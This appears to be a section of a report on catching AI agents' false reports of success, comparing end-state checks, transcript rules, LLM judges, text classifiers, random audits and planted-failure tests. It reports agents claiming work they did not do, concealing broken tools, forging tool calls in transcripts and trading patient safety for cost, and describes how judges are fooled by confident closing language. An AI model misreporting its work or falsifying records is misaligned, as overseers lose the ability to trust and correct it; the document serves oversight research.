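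The number of files an agent touched is a poor measure of how carefully it read them. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had touched every file, so the check found no problem, but it had seen only 57% of the lines. In another run, Claude Fable 5 opened the file containing a disabled fraud alarm, the only defect planted in that task, and didn't report it.

Programs can also check actions against a company's procedures. Mohammadi's checker applied eight rules to the support desk's transcripts and found 200 of the 300 planted faults, with no false alarms in 100 correct runs. It missed all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule required reading the policy. Mohammadi later tried a rule that fixed the sequence of steps, which caught all 50 but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the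 original rules had passed. Agents can often do a job properly in more than one sequence, so strict rules may give the supervisor a lot of needless work.

If no program can make the comparison, somebody has to read the transcript, which may be very long. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that runs alongside an agent, records its messages, tool calls and files, and links its conclusions to the actions behind them. A reviewer could start from a claim such as "I tested the payment page" and go straight to the test, if there was one. The recording software must be outside the agent's control, because agents in the Hugging Face incident inserted fake tool calls into their transcripts.

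### A second model as judge

Companies often save reading time by having a second language model, called a judge, decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on customer-service runs, using five kinds of prompt. Some prompts included the whole transcript, while others left out the agent's messages, added a checklist or told the judge to review the conversation turn by turn.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

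The highest score for any combination was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own description of the task and the expected actions, so a lack of information about the task does not explain the poor results.

Advani attributes this to the judges' trust in confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the real outcome. The judges also consistently scored honest failures as more suspicious than false successes. A supervisor who worked through a judge's list, most suspicious first, would therefore spend much of the day on failures that agents had already admitted.

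Closing language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the final message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered that of another judge, DeepSeek-R1. Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, but this is weak evidence about the judges because every AppWorld run in the comparison had failed. A perfect judge of whether the task was complete would have given every run the same answer and scored 0.5.

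The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also well behind current models. And in Mohammadi's tests, a small model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the agent's reply unchanged, and none of the 100 correct runs. When the same model saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

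With only 100 correct runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, nearly half of the judge's flags would be wrong if 5% of real runs were faulty. An even smaller model flagged 99% of the faults, but it also flagged every correct run. A company choosing a judge therefore needs to know how often it raises false alarms as well as how many faults it catches.

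The better judge was also poor at checking what the agent told the customer. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to each of 50 replies. The judge flagged one of the promises every time, but it flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. A false report of success is also an untrue statement in the reply, so this weakness may matter more for catching false reports than the judge's perfect result on skipped steps.

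A judge that only reads text can't tell whether a refund was issued if the transcript doesn't show it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence themselves, for example by querying a database or running code. Shi and colleagues tested this approach on web searches, databases, files and office documents. For all but the searches, they replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge inspect it with tools.

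Access to tools and the final state raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of real positives it finds. The improvement is useful, but the score is still low, since a judge that approved everything would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

These judges also take longer and cost more. You et al. warn that the material the judges read may contain malicious instructions, and that the judges' tools may have unintended side effects. Read-only access would at least prevent a judge from altering the evidence.

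If a company relies on a judge, it should measure what share of failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle real transactions, argues that companies should use this miss rate to correct the quality figures they report. For example, if a judge catches a fifth of failures and flags 2% of runs, with no false alarms, the real failure rate is 10%.

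### Simple text classifiers

Advani got better results from the simple classifier mentioned earlier. It counts words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labeled examples which of them tend to accompany false success. It scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in its training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes roughly four seconds.

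On AppWorld, a version of the classifier that used the sequence of app calls instead of words scored 0.95. Again, all the runs had failed, so the classifier was only separating false claims of success from failures the agents had admitted, which a supervisor can do by reading the agent's report. The 0.83 is more relevant because it measures how well the classifier separates false claims of success from true ones.

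Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the figures appear to come from different mixes of runs. False successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10%. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so it is fairer to compare the classifier's 0.83 with the judge's 0.64.

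The classifier's main drawback is that it needs labeled data from the setting where it is used. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored at most about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Someone has to find out what actually happened to produce those labels, so a classifier can extend an end-state check but not replace it. The labels also go out of date. A classifier trained on agents from 2024 scored at best 0.73 on newer ones.

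### A second party who can see the result

False successes made up only 3% of failures in Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. If that access explains the low rate, companies could cheaply reduce false successes by letting customers check results without relying on the agent. For example, an airline's payment system, rather than the agent, could notify customers of refunds. Customers already know what they asked for, so nobody has to formally specify the required state.

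Customers would miss some errors, though. They are unlikely to know that an agent skipped an eligibility check, and they may not complain if it refunds them too much.

Advani treats the effect of this access as only a hypothesis, and the telecom tasks differed in other ways too. Some involved troubleshooting a device, where a failed repair may be more obvious to the agent. A better test would give the simulated airline customers the same kind of access and change nothing else.

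### Agents that check each other

The second party could also be another agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of organizing this in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a manager agent divided the work of building a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both goals was impossible with the data provided.

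The teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 5 points or less with two older models.

Review by other agents did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and review by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models, but only partly.

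The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they did find. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

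In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for meeting it and had authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent, but in the news task one model's team improved only partly.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied how agents traded safety against cost, not whether they reported their work truthfully, and they tested only Claude models. Still, their findings suggest that a checking agent should be responsible for the finished result, have a written standard to check it against, and be able to stop or correct the work. An agent that approves one module at a time may never run the complete program.

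### Random audits

In a random audit, a supervisor picks some reports by chance and checks the work behind them thoroughly. If a share *p* of claims is false, the chance that *n* random claims are all true is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, the supervisor therefore needs:

**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

This gives 26 checks at the 11% rate estimated for airline tasks and about 750 at the 0.4% estimated for telecom. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answers. By the same formula, if 100 random checks find no false claims, the true rate is probably below 3%.

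Measuring the rate takes more work than finding one example. A supervisor would need to check roughly 420 claims to estimate a rate of about 11% to within 3 percentage points.

These numbers assume that the auditor never makes a mistake. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false claims, the number of checks needed rises from 26 to 53. Such mistakes are plausible even when people have the full record. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that an existing dataset had rated as successful and rejected eight of them. In one of the rejected runs, the agent was supposed to find a product pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

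Auditing only the hard or suspicious cases would give a misleading rate, because agents also report false success on easy tasks.

Audits also prevent little harm on their own. If 110 of 1,000 claims are false, 26 random checks will find about three of them. That is enough to show that the reports are unreliable, but someone still has to find and correct the other 107.

### Tasks that cannot be completed

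A supervisor can also create failures on purpose and see whether the agent reports them. Guo and colleagues did this with broken tools and missing documents. The method takes little work because nobody has to establish whether the agent succeeded. A judge only needs to check something simple, such as whether the agent said that the file would not open.

Tests like these should resemble the agent's real work as closely as possible. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed failures much more often when they had to answer in a strict format or carry out several tasks in a row. Instructions meant to discourage deception helped only a little. If a company's reporting form has a field for "completed" but no space for problems, the test should use that form.

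A supervisor can check an agent's review work by planting defects for it to find. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model found each defect when they gave it only the relevant files, and that it reported nothing after they removed the defect. Without these checks, a missed defect might mean only that it was too hard to find or was not really there.

An agent that passes such a test may still not report ordinary failures. GPT-5, for example, always admitted that it could not download a nonexistent document but often did not mention a broken file reader. Work that an agent leaves unfinished may also produce no error, and models may behave differently if they recognize a test. An agent that passes may therefore need other checks, as one that fails clearly does.

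### One supervisor and many agents

These methods differ so much in the effort they take that it makes sense to choose among them by how much harm an error would do and whether someone could reverse it. Suppose one person supervises 40 airline agents that together report success on 1,000 tasks a day. The task counts and checking times here are invented, but the 11% share of false claims about reservations and refunds comes from the airline estimate.

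| Task | Reports of success | If the agent is wrong | Check | Supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about fares | 600 | Usually cheap to correct | Random audit of 26 answers, at 2 minutes each | 52 minutes |
| Change a reservation | 300 | Reversible if someone notices soon | End-state check on every change; the supervisor spends 3 minutes on each of 33 mismatches | 99 minutes |
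| Pay a refund | 100 | Hard to recover | The supervisor spends 1 minute approving each payment; an end-state check follows, with 3 minutes for each of 11 mismatches | 133 minutes |

The total is 284 minutes, a little under five hours. In an eight-hour day, that would leave the supervisor about three hours for the agents' questions and the failures they admit. Checking all 1,000 reports by hand at two minutes each would take 33 hours.

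The approval screen for refunds should show the amount and card from the pending payment rather than the agent's summary, so that the supervisor doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. The payment system should also notify the customer directly, so that a second person can spot an error.

The fare questions get the lightest check because a wrong answer usually does little harm, not because agents answer them reliably. If false claims are as common there as in the other tasks, one day's audit has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.4% of claims are false, reaching that chance would take about a month of audits. Questions where a wrong answer could make someone miss a flight belong in a stricter category.

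Some reservation changes will be too unusual for an end-state check to cover. Ordinary changes produce about 33 labeled false successes a day, so after three days the airline would have roughly the 100 examples it needs to train a classifier. The classifier could pick out the most suspicious of the unusual changes for the supervisor to read. The airline could also run transcript rules on every conversation to find skipped eligibility checks, which neither the customer nor the final database would reveal.

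A sudden rise in mismatches probably means many agents are using the same broken tool. The software should then pause that type of task for every agent, because a reservation change can usually wait an hour and the supervisor can't investigate dozens of identical failures at once.

Someone also has to test the checks. A colleague could enter a wrong refund in a test copy of the database every week and confirm that the end-state check catches it. When the airline switches to a new model, it should repeat the impossible tasks and restart the audit count, because the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one.
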